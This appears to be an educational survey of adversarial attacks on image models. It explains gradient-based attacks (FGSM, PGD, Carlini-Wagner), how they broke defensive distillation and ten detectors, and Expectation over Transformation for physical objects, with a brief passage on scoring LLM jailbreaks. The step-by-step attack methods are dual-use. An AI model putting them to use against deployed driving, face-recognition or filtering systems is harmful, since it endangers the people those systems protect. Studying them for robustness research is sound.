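# Adversarial attacks beyond image classification: captioning, retrieval, question answering, driving and face recognition

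## What is an adversarial example when the output is not a class label?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, though a person would still read it correctly. It is typically a photograph with a faint pattern, called the perturbation, added to it. Early work mostly concerned image classifiers, which are neural networks that give a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "ostrich". Other networks write captions, rank search results, answer questions, steer cars, or decide whether two photographs show the same face. An attacker can try to make these fail too, but must first decide what counts as failure, because a caption or a steering angle isn't simply right or wrong the way a label is.

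*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) credits the discovery of adversarial examples to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2013 got the classifier AlexNet to label a picture of a dog an ostrich by changing it too slightly for a viewer to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the same altered picture often also fooled classifiers with a different design or different training pictures. Spammers had already been rewording their mail for years to get it past filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first released in 2013) turned this kind of evasion into a general search procedure and tried it on handwritten digits and on detectors of malicious PDF files. Researchers still disagree about why adversarial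 examples exist. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls even the simplest version of the problem, small changes to pixels, "largely unsolved".

### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and colleagues described their attacker in these three terms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and also by the stage of learning and the kind of data.

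An untargeted attack succeeds if the model produces any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces the one output that the attacker chose in advance. Some targets are much harder to reach than others. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) aimed their targeted attacks at a random wrong label, the easiest wrong label and the hardest. One of their better attacks on handwritten digits succeeded every time in all three cases, but the hardest label required a perturbation about three times as large as the easiest.

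A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs, which may be the model's scores or only its final answer. An attacker who sees no outputs can still craft an adversarial example on a surrogate model, a stand-in they have access to, and hope that the example transfers, meaning that it also works on the real model.

Biggio and colleagues tested the surrogate idea on PDF detectors that count how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file. Removing a keyword tends to corrupt the file, so they let the attacker only add keywords. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector (one that adds up weighted keyword counts) almost always evaded it with 5 to 10 additions. They then withheld the detector and gave the attacker only 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector had trained on, with the detector's label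 for each. By training a surrogate on those files, the attacker evaded the real detector nearly as often.

### How large is a change?

The perturbation budget, usually written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change that the attacker may make. Stating it requires a distance between the original input $x$ and the altered input $x'$. With $\delta = x' - x$ for the perturbation, three distances are common:

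- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

Suppose a grey picture has four pixels, $x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40)$, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker changes it to $x' = (0.50, 0.23, 0.76, 0.40)$, so $\delta = (0, 0.03, -0.04, 0)$. Two pixels differ, so the $L_0$ distance is 2. The $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$, and the $L_\infty$ distance is 0.04.

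If the attacker had shifted all four pixels by 0.04, the $L_\infty$ distance would have stayed at 0.04, while $L_2$ would have risen to 0.08 and $L_0$ to 4. The gap between $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ grows with the size of the picture. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a shift of 16/255 in every colour value (about 6% of the brightness range) gives an $L_2$ distance of about 24. A budget is therefore meaningful only when the distance it refers to is specified.

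None of these distances matches how people judge whether two images look alike. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes most of its pixel values, but hardly anyone would notice. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measures perceived similarity perfectly, and use these three mainly because earlier papers did.

### How to search for the perturbation

A network's loss is a number that measures how badly its output fits a stated answer. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input instead. Carlini and Wagner write the attacker's problem as

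$$\text{minimise}\quad D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad\text{such that}\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

$D$ is one of the distances above. The function $f$ is a loss that is low when the attacker has reached the goal; they build it so that it is zero or less exactly when the model gives the chosen label. The condition at the end keeps all $n$ pixel values between black and white. The constant $c$ sets how much success counts against size. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, the attack rarely worked with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always worked, but it changed the picture more than it had to. So they search for the smallest $c$ that still succeeds. (They compared seven versions of $f$ and preferred one that uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives each option before turning them into probabilities.)

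Only $f$ in the formula refers to a label, so an attacker can target a captioning model or a face matcher by replacing $f$ and keeping the rest.

Many papers turn the problem round: they fix the budget and look for the perturbation that does the most damage within it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

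Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the set of weights and $y$ is the correct answer. The attacker runs the picture through the network and computes the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ then gives one number per pixel, which is how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The attacker multiplies these signs by $\varepsilon$ and adds the result to the picture, which moves every pixel by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss.

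Suppose the gradient for the four-pixel picture is $(2.0, -0.1, 0.3, -1.5)$ and the budget is 0.04. The new picture is $(0.54, 0.16, 0.84, 0.36)$, and the loss should rise by roughly $0.04 \times (2.0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 1.5) = 0.156$. Random noise of the same size would, on average, leave the loss about the same, because the increases and decreases cancel. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen output and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

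This method is crude, but Goodfellow and colleagues used it with a budget of 0.25 to give a simple classifier of handwritten digits a 99.9% error rate. A stronger network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are plainly visible, though people can still read the digits. On a colour photograph, they needed a budget of only 0.007 in the one case they showed.

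The single step relies on the gradient at the original picture, and the gradient changes as the picture does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

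1. Pick a random starting point $x^0$ within the budget around the original picture. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture $x^t$.
3. Move every pixel by the small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project, which is what $\Pi$ stands for: bring the result back to the nearest allowed picture. With an $L_\infty$ budget this only means clipping. If the first pixel began at 0.50 and two steps of 0.03 have taken it to 0.56, a budget of 0.04 puts it back at 0.54.
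5. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then start again from other random points and keep the best result.

Biggio and colleagues' procedure was already built on the same gradient step followed by a projection. Mądry and colleagues added evidence that the search seldom gets stuck at a poor solution. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses lay close together with no outliers. From these experiments they conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better. The conjecture assumes that the gradient is informative. When Biggio and colleagues attacked small neural networks, the gradient was close to zero over wide regions, so the search stopped after a few steps and the networks looked robust. Evasion became much more frequent when they added a term that pulled each malicious file toward known harmless ones.

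In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared single-step and ten-step attacks. They used one network, ResNet-50, to alter 1,000 photographs, with the changes limited to 16/255. The single-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the photographs, and the ten-step attack, which used smaller steps, fooled it on 99.6%. But the single-step attack did better on each of seven other undefended networks, with success rates of 11.9% to 54.6%, compared with 7.5% to 36.5% for the ten-step attack. A near-perfect success rate on the attacker's own model is therefore weak evidence that the attack will work on other models.

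### What changes with the task

Attacks soon spread beyond classification. By 2021 Akhtar and colleagues considered them well established for object detection, tracking and segmentation (assigning every pixel to an object). The table gives typical losses and success criteria, though individual studies vary. Two of its rows involve an encoder, the part of a model that turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar inputs should have embeddings that lie close together.

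| Task | Output | What the attacker tries to lower | Usual criterion of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | One label | The improbability of the chosen label | The chosen label scores highest; if untargeted, any wrong label does |
| Captioning | A sequence of words | The improbability of each word in the chosen sentence, summed over the sentence | The model writes that exact sentence, or one with chosen keywords |
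| Image search | A ranking of a collection | The distance between the query's embedding and that of the item to promote | The item enters the top results, or the correct items drop out of them |
| Questions about a text | An answer span, given by its first and last word | The probability of the correct first and last word | The answer overlaps less, or not at all, with the correct one |
| Driving | A steering angle | The gap between the predicted angle and the attacker's angle | The angle is off by more than a set number of degrees, or the car leaves its lane |
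| Object detection | Boxes, each with a label and a confidence | The confidence of every box that covers the object | No box above the confidence threshold covers the object |
| Face recognition | The distance between two embeddings | The distance to another person's face; to avoid recognition, the attacker raises the distance to their own | The distance crosses the system's threshold for "same person" |

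"Untargeted" means different things for different tasks. When each picture has one correct label, any other label is an error. But if a captioning model that used to write "a dog on the grass" now writes "a puppy on a lawn", its output has changed completely but is still correct. Targets also differ in difficulty. A captioning model that gives each word of a ten-word target sentence a 90% probability will produce the whole sentence only about 35% of the time. For steering, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that meet the study's own criterion) can depend heavily on the threshold. If four altered frames shift the angle by 2, 6, 12 and 20 degrees, the rate is 75% with a threshold of 5 degrees and 25% with a threshold of 15.

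So a 90% success rate against a captioning model and a 60% rate against a face matcher don't show that the captioning model is weaker. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the general point for attacks on language models in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A success rate estimates an underlying probability that depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each study measured its own properly. The paper likens the usual practice to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. The number of tries also matters, because an attack that works 10% of the time has about an 88% chance of working at least once in twenty independent tries, and a paper could report either figure.

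When the output is free text, an attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the output is scored. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tests eight jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, on three models. The average success rate was 68.3%, 26.8% or 20.0%, depending on which of three scoring procedures was used. One jailbreak had the highest success rate under one procedure, at 52.7%, but a rate of 6.7% under another. Jailbreaks are not small changes to pictures, but the same scoring problem arises when a model answers questions about pictures in its own words.

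### Words and physical objects

Gradient search suits pixels because their brightness is almost continuous. Image files store brightness in 256 levels, so the attacker rounds the values at the end. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were so small that rounding weakened them slightly, but changing one pixel value at a time could restore their strength.

Text is discrete, so a gradient may point from the embedding of "cat" toward a point that matches no word. Biggio and colleagues faced a similar problem with keyword counts, which must be whole numbers, and proposed making the permitted change that best aligns with the gradient. This kind of search works poorly on large language models. Rando and colleagues describe it as close to random search and report that people writing attacks by hand still beat the automatic methods.

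Limiting the distance between the original and altered input also fails for text. Inserting the single word "not" is a tiny edit, but it may reverse the correct answer, in which case the model should change its answer. An attack on a reading-comprehension model needs a different limit, such as requiring that an added sentence leave the correct answer unchanged, and often a person has to check that it does.

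Akhtar and colleagues call an attack physical, as opposed to digital, when the attacker alters an object rather than the numbers that reach the network. A sticker on a road sign has to work from different distances and angles and in varying light, and a printer or camera would lose a pattern that shifts each pixel by 1%. Physical attacks therefore often use visible changes. A common form is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that is limited in area but can contain any colours, so an $L_\infty$ budget is of no use. Akhtar and colleagues point out that the standard definition, which bounds the size of $\delta$, excludes such patches. Their broader definition requires only that the altered picture belong to the set of pictures for which people would accept the original answer as correct. No formula defines that set, so researchers have to judge in each study whether, for example, a stop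 sign with stickers on it still counts as an ordinary stop sign.

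## What did Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack reveal?

By 2016, defensive distillation looked like an unusually strong defence against adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that this different way of training a classifier cut an attack's success rate from about 95% to less than 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, then built an attack that succeeded every time, with or without the defence. They released it in August 2016 and presented it at a security conference in 2017.

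### How defensive distillation works

The last step of a classifier is the softmax, which turns logits (the raw scores) into probabilities. Distillation first divides every logit $z_i$ by a number $T$, the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, and 50.5% and 49.5% at a temperature of 100.

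Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had devised distillation to pass on what a large network had learned to a smaller one. Papernot and colleagues kept the two networks the same size:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training pictures at the same temperature and record the probabilities it gives. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1", where the ordinary label is just "7".
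3. Train a second network, with the same architecture, on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

They expected soft labels to keep the second network from fitting each training picture too tightly, so that small changes to the input would change its output less. The gradient would then be smaller, which should hinder attacks that use it to choose how to alter the input.

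For the test they used their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It picks the few pixels that matter most for the chosen label, sets them to an extreme value, and stops after 112 changes. They took 100 pictures from each of two data sets and tried to get each picture classified as each of the nine wrong labels. On MNIST, small grey images of handwritten digits, distillation at a temperature of 100 lowered the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) found that distillation also cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method on digits, from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

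Papernot and colleagues also argued that the defence would not start an arms race. They considered the existing attacks nearly optimal against any model, and did not see how knowing about distillation would help an attacker.

### Why it seemed to work

Training at a temperature of 100 has the side effect of making a network's logits much larger. If a normally trained network would give the correct digit a logit 2 higher than the runner-up's, a network whose softmax divides every logit by 100 has to learn a gap of 200 to express the same preference. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a picture's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one.

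At deployment the temperature goes back to 1, but the logits stay large. With a gap of 200, the runner-up's probability is about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can store is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the runner-up's probability as 0 and the winner's as 1. The slope of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is now 0 for both. The softmax has saturated, so an attack can't use the gradient of the probabilities to choose how to change the input.

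Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax makes the gap 2 again, so the two probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and $p(1-p)$ is about 0.105. The slope with respect to the original logit is 100 times smaller, about 0.001, but a computer handles that easily. The network therefore already contained the information the attacker needed. It also gives the same labels as before, because the division doesn't change the order of the classes.

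Papernot and colleagues had noticed the vanishing gradients and considered them a benefit. On 7,908 of 10,000 test photographs, the average gradient of the distilled network was below $10^{-40}$. They took this to mean that the network had become smoother, so an attacker would have to change a picture more to fool it.

The first published break needed only small repairs to JSMA. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by $T$, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The repaired attack reached its chosen label on 96.4% of digits, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels, so distillation had not made the digits any harder to attack. (They had tuned the attack for distilled networks and warn that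 the comparison isn't quite fair.)

Saturation does not explain every failure. JSMA in its original form uses logits, which don't saturate, but it gives all of them equal weight. It may reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 because the same pixel raises the logit of a very unlikely class by 15. Distillation makes these irrelevant changes 100 times larger. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why.

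### The attack in full

The stronger attack starts from the problem in the previous section: minimise the size of the perturbation plus $c$ times a loss $f$. For a target label $t$, the loss is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$ for the altered picture $x'$. The inner part is the margin by which the best competing class beats the target. If the target's logit is 3 and the best competitor's is 5, the loss is 2. Once the target leads, the margin is negative, and the number $\kappa$ (kappa) sets how far it may fall. With $\kappa = 0$ the search gains nothing from a further lead, so it stops pushing as soon as the label flips. With $\kappa = 10$ it gains until the target leads by 10, which produces what the paper calls a high-confidence adversarial example. Because the loss never passes through the softmax, saturation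 doesn't affect it.

The search must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping the values after each step disturbs search methods that build up momentum from earlier steps. Clipping inside the loss creates flat spots: once a pixel has gone past 1, a small change to it makes no difference, so its gradient is zero and it stays there. Carlini and Wagner instead search over a new variable $w$ and compute each pixel from it:

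$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big).$$

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever value $w_i$ takes. A $w_i$ of 0 gives a mid-grey 0.5, and a $w_i$ of 1 gives 0.88.

The $L_2$ version of the attack then runs as follows:

1. Choose a target label and a first value for $c$.
2. Use gradient descent to find the $w$ that minimises $\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$.
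3. If the result has the target label, try a smaller $c$; if not, try a larger one. This binary search homes in on the smallest $c$ that works. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of it, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each.
4. Start again from random points near the original picture and keep the closest adversarial example.

Gradient descent handles the other two distances badly, so they need extra work. For $L_0$, the attack runs the $L_2$ version repeatedly. After each success, it estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering the loss, restores the least useful pixel to its original value, and freezes it. It stops when the $L_2$ attack fails with the remaining pixels. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them.

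For $L_\infty$, the difficulty is that only the most-changed pixel counts. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, gradient descent shrinks the first and lets the second grow, then does the reverse. The attack therefore penalises every change larger than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{minimise}\quad c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\, 0).$$

The threshold starts at 1. Each time all changes fit under it, the attack lowers it by 10% and searches again.

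### Why the choice of loss matters

Carlini and Wagner compared their seven candidate losses on 1,000 random cases, using the $L_2$ distance. The table shows results for four of these losses on digits, using a random target label and the tanh variable. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Loss | Success | Average $L_2$ change |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (the improbability of the target label) | 100% | 4.35 |
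| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 |

The two middle losses seem to need small changes to the image partly because they solved only the easier cases. With the hardest target label, the probability margin succeeded 18% of the time and the logit margin succeeded every time. Cross-entropy, the loss most earlier papers had proposed, also always succeeded, but its perturbations were about a quarter larger.

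The explanation is that no single value of the constant $c$ suits the whole search. Along a straight line from a picture to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost evenly, but its probability stays near zero and then rises sharply. For one of the weaker losses, the gradient was around $2^{-20}$ at the original picture and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, about half a million times steeper. A $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the search should be keeping the perturbation small. These networks were undistilled, so a poor loss can make even an undefended network look robust.

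The loss also seems to account for most of the success against distillation. Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 attack failed on distilled networks until Carlini and Wagner changed its loss to the logit margin.

### Results with and without distillation

The main tests used 1,000 pictures each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same architecture as in the distillation paper, and used an existing network, Inception v3, for ImageNet. All three versions of the attack reached the target label every time on all three data sets.

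On ordinary networks, the $L_0$ and $L_2$ versions needed perturbations only a tenth to a half as large as the best earlier attacks did. The $L_\infty$ version improved less on earlier attacks. The fast gradient sign method reached a random target label on 2% of the ImageNet photographs, but a version that took many small steps reached it on 99%, with somewhat larger changes than the $L_\infty$ version made.

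They then distilled the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at a temperature of 100. Every attack again succeeded on every picture. These are the average perturbations for a random target label:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

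Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This is slightly too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ perturbations nearly doubled in size. But an $L_2$ change of 0.60 in a picture of that size is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 1% of the brightness range, so distillation hinders the attacker little. The older attack's success rate fell sharply as the temperature rose from $T = 1$ to $T = 100$, but the size of the perturbation that the new attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

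A second test did not use the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary surrogate network and tried them on another network. They first used two ordinary networks, trained on separate halves of the digits. As they raised $\kappa$ from 0 to 20, the share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily to nearly 100%. When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100%, but only at $\kappa = 40$. An attacker could therefore beat the defence without knowing the distilled network's weights, by making examples that fooled the surrogate by a wide margin.

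Papernot and McDaniel, inventors of the defence, accepted the result in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). They wrote that attackers could now evade the defence both by transfer and by optimisation, and attributed the second weakness to gradient masking, meaning that distillation had destroyed the gradients the attacks relied on without reducing the model's errors. They proposed a new version that trains the second network to put doubtful inputs in an extra "outlier" class. They tested it only on digits, called the evaluation preliminary, and reported that the optimisation attack could still succeed for some values of $\kappa$. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found problems related to gradient masking in many more defences.

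### Ten ways to detect adversarial examples

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved hard, other researchers tried to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network, or an extra class in the original one, to flag altered pictures. Three used principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions in which it varies most. Two applied other statistical tests, and the last two blurred the picture or added randomness to the network.

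Each detector could face three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows it completely, and one who knows how it works but has to train a surrogate of it. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. One detector that reads the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. With examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 81% and also rejected 28% of normal pictures.

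Other detectors worked well until the attacker took them into account. An additional class for adversarial digits caught 98.5% of them when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with that class included, they succeeded every time, and the average perturbation grew by only 10%. To attack a detector that was a separate network, they merged it with the classifier into one function with an extra class, whose score is the classifier's highest logit multiplied by one plus the detector's score. If the highest logit is 8, a detector score of 0.5, meaning "altered", gives the extra class a score of 12 and makes it the prediction, while a detector score of −0.5 gives it only 4, so the classifier's original label stands. An attack that makes the merged function predict an ordinary label therefore fools both networks at once. This attack also succeeded every time.

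Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. In MNIST, the pixels along the border are almost always exactly black, and typical attacks change them slightly. One of the principal-component detectors was detecting this difference, which was absent on CIFAR-10. Another detector measured how closely a picture's features resembled those of training pictures with the same label. It caught altered digits, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial example scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

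The hardest of the ten detectors to defeat relied on randomness. It runs the picture through the network about 30 times, switching off random neurons each time (a technique called dropout), and flags the picture if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the first attack designed for it. That attack failed because the detector computes its variation from probabilities, so no single value of $c$ worked throughout the search. Carlini and Wagner then added up the logit-margin loss over many random versions of the network, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual perturbation, which was still invisible. They call this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

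Carlini and Wagner conclude that nobody had yet found a general property that separates adversarial examples from normal pictures. They advise anyone who proposes a defence to test it with both a strong iterative attack and an attack designed for that defence, to report how many normal pictures it rejects, and to test it on more than handwritten digits. They also ask for published code, which seven of the ten detectors lacked.

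### What followed from the two papers

A successful attack sets an upper limit on a network's robustness, given by the size of the perturbation it found, but very little can be concluded from a failed one, which may have failed for a reason as trivial as rounding. A defence therefore needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. For the same reason, the claim that distillation would not start an arms race was mistaken. However, breaking ten detectors does not show that every defence must fail.

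Both papers tested only image classifiers, and the detector study used only the two data sets of small images. Neither tested whether captioning models, search engines or driving systems have the same weakness. Other researchers soon adapted the logit margin to captions, but whether it works there has to be tested separately.

The attack is still a common test but is no longer sufficient on its own. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as generally stronger but slower than the fast gradient sign method, and often a better benchmark for defences. Much of its running time is spent searching for $c$. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. One of the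 four uses a rescaled logit margin.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same limit on computation. Very few outperformed the rest, and different implementations of the same attack could give very different results. They list the difference of logits among the losses that most attacks now use. They also found five programming errors in attack code, so a defence can still look strong because the attack code is faulty. AutoAttack's fixed settings remove one source of such mistakes, but they also prevent it from adapting to each defence, so a new defence still needs an attack designed for it.

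## What did Athalye and colleagues reveal in 2018?

"Athalye and colleagues, 2018" can refer to either of two papers published at the same conference, both with Anish Athalye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as first author. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, released a year before the conference, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) made pictures and solid objects that a classifier misreads from many angles. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke most of a group of new defences, partly with the method from the first paper. Both papers attack only image classifiers, but their methods work on any model through which an attacker can compute or approximate a gradient.

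### Do adversarial images survive a change of viewpoint?

The attacks described so far alter one fixed picture, but as a car approaches a sign, its camera captures the sign at a different size and angle in every frame. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested this with stop signs in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They altered pictures of the signs so that YOLO, a network that locates and names the objects in a scene, would miss the signs, then printed the pictures on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances.

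From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. From 1.5 metres it detected 28% and 27%, so the perturbation made almost no difference. This is weak evidence, though, because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at that distance. Lu and colleagues think the fine pattern was lost at the greater distance. A coarser pattern, made with the fast gradient sign method against a traffic-sign classifier, worked better from farther away.

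Athalye and colleagues asked whether anyone could make an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions. If no one could, they expected such examples to become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### Expectation over Transformation

Athalye and his co-authors answered the question by putting the changes of view into the search itself. Their method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), looks for one altered input that works on average over a whole range of transformations, such as rotations, changes of lighting and camera noise:

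$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^* \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, \big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \big\rVert_2\Big].$$

$T$ is the range of transformations, with a probability for each, and $t$ is one transformation drawn from it. $P(y^* \mid t(x'))$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the target label $y^*$ for the transformed picture. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all draws. The second term penalises visible changes, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. This term measures the changes in LAB, a way of writing colours as numbers in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. The original and altered pictures both go through the transformation before they are compared, so that the term measures the difference in what the camera captures.

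Suppose there are only three views. One perturbation gives the target label a probability of 99% in the first view and 2% in each of the others. A second perturbation gives it 60% in all three. An attack designed for the first view alone would produce the first perturbation. EOT favors the second because its average log-probability is higher, at about −0.5 compared with −2.6.

The range of transformations is usually infinite, so the algorithm works with samples:

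1. Choose a target label and a range of transformations.
2. Draw a batch of transformations at random.
3. Apply each of them to the current altered picture, run the classifier on the results, and trace the gradient back through the classifier and the transformation to the original pixels.
4. Average the gradients, take a small step in that direction, and clip the pixel values to the permitted range.
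5. Repeat with new draws. At the end, test the result on transformations that the search did not use.

Step 4 is legitimate because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

For a solid object, the attacker controls the texture (its surface colouring), and the transformation renders a picture of the object in some pose. For a fixed pose and lighting, rendering is just a multiplication and an addition, $t(x) = Mx + b$, so it is easy to trace a gradient through it. Each pixel on the screen is a weighted mixture of points on the texture. If a screen pixel takes 70% of its colour from one point and 30% from another, a gradient of 2 at that pixel passes back as 1.4 and 0.6. The attackers modified an existing renderer to output these weights and recomputed them for every pose.

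### The turtle and the baseball

In all the experiments, the attackers targeted Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights they had, and chose target labels at random. In the first experiment, they altered 1,000 flat photographs and showed each to the classifier under 1,000 random combinations of rotation (up to 22.5 degrees either way), scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of the views and a correct label in 0.9%. It gave a correct label in 70.0% of the views of the original photographs.

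The second experiment used computer models of ten objects, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target labels for each. The search averaged over 40 poses at every step. In new poses the classifier gave the target label 83.4% of the time on average, but a minority of the 200 textures did much worse.

For the third experiment, Athalye and colleagues had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in full colour. The printer reproduced colours badly, and differently from one print to the next, so they added random colour errors to the range of transformations, along with camera noise and varied lighting. They then walked around each object and took 100 photographs.

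| Object | Target label | Classified as target | Other wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it didn't give an adversarial print the target label, it often chose a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

This disproves the idea that a change of viewpoint reliably destroys an adversarial example. It does not fully answer the doubt about distance, because the search for the two printed objects varied the camera's distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a difference of a fifth, while the stop-sign experiment had tripled it. The physical evidence is also limited to two objects and one classifier. Withstanding a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and some of the altered objects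 have visible patterns, though people can still tell what they are.

By December 2017 the doubters had changed their position. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported patterns that fooled YOLO and a second detector, including on physical objects, though the perturbations had to be large.

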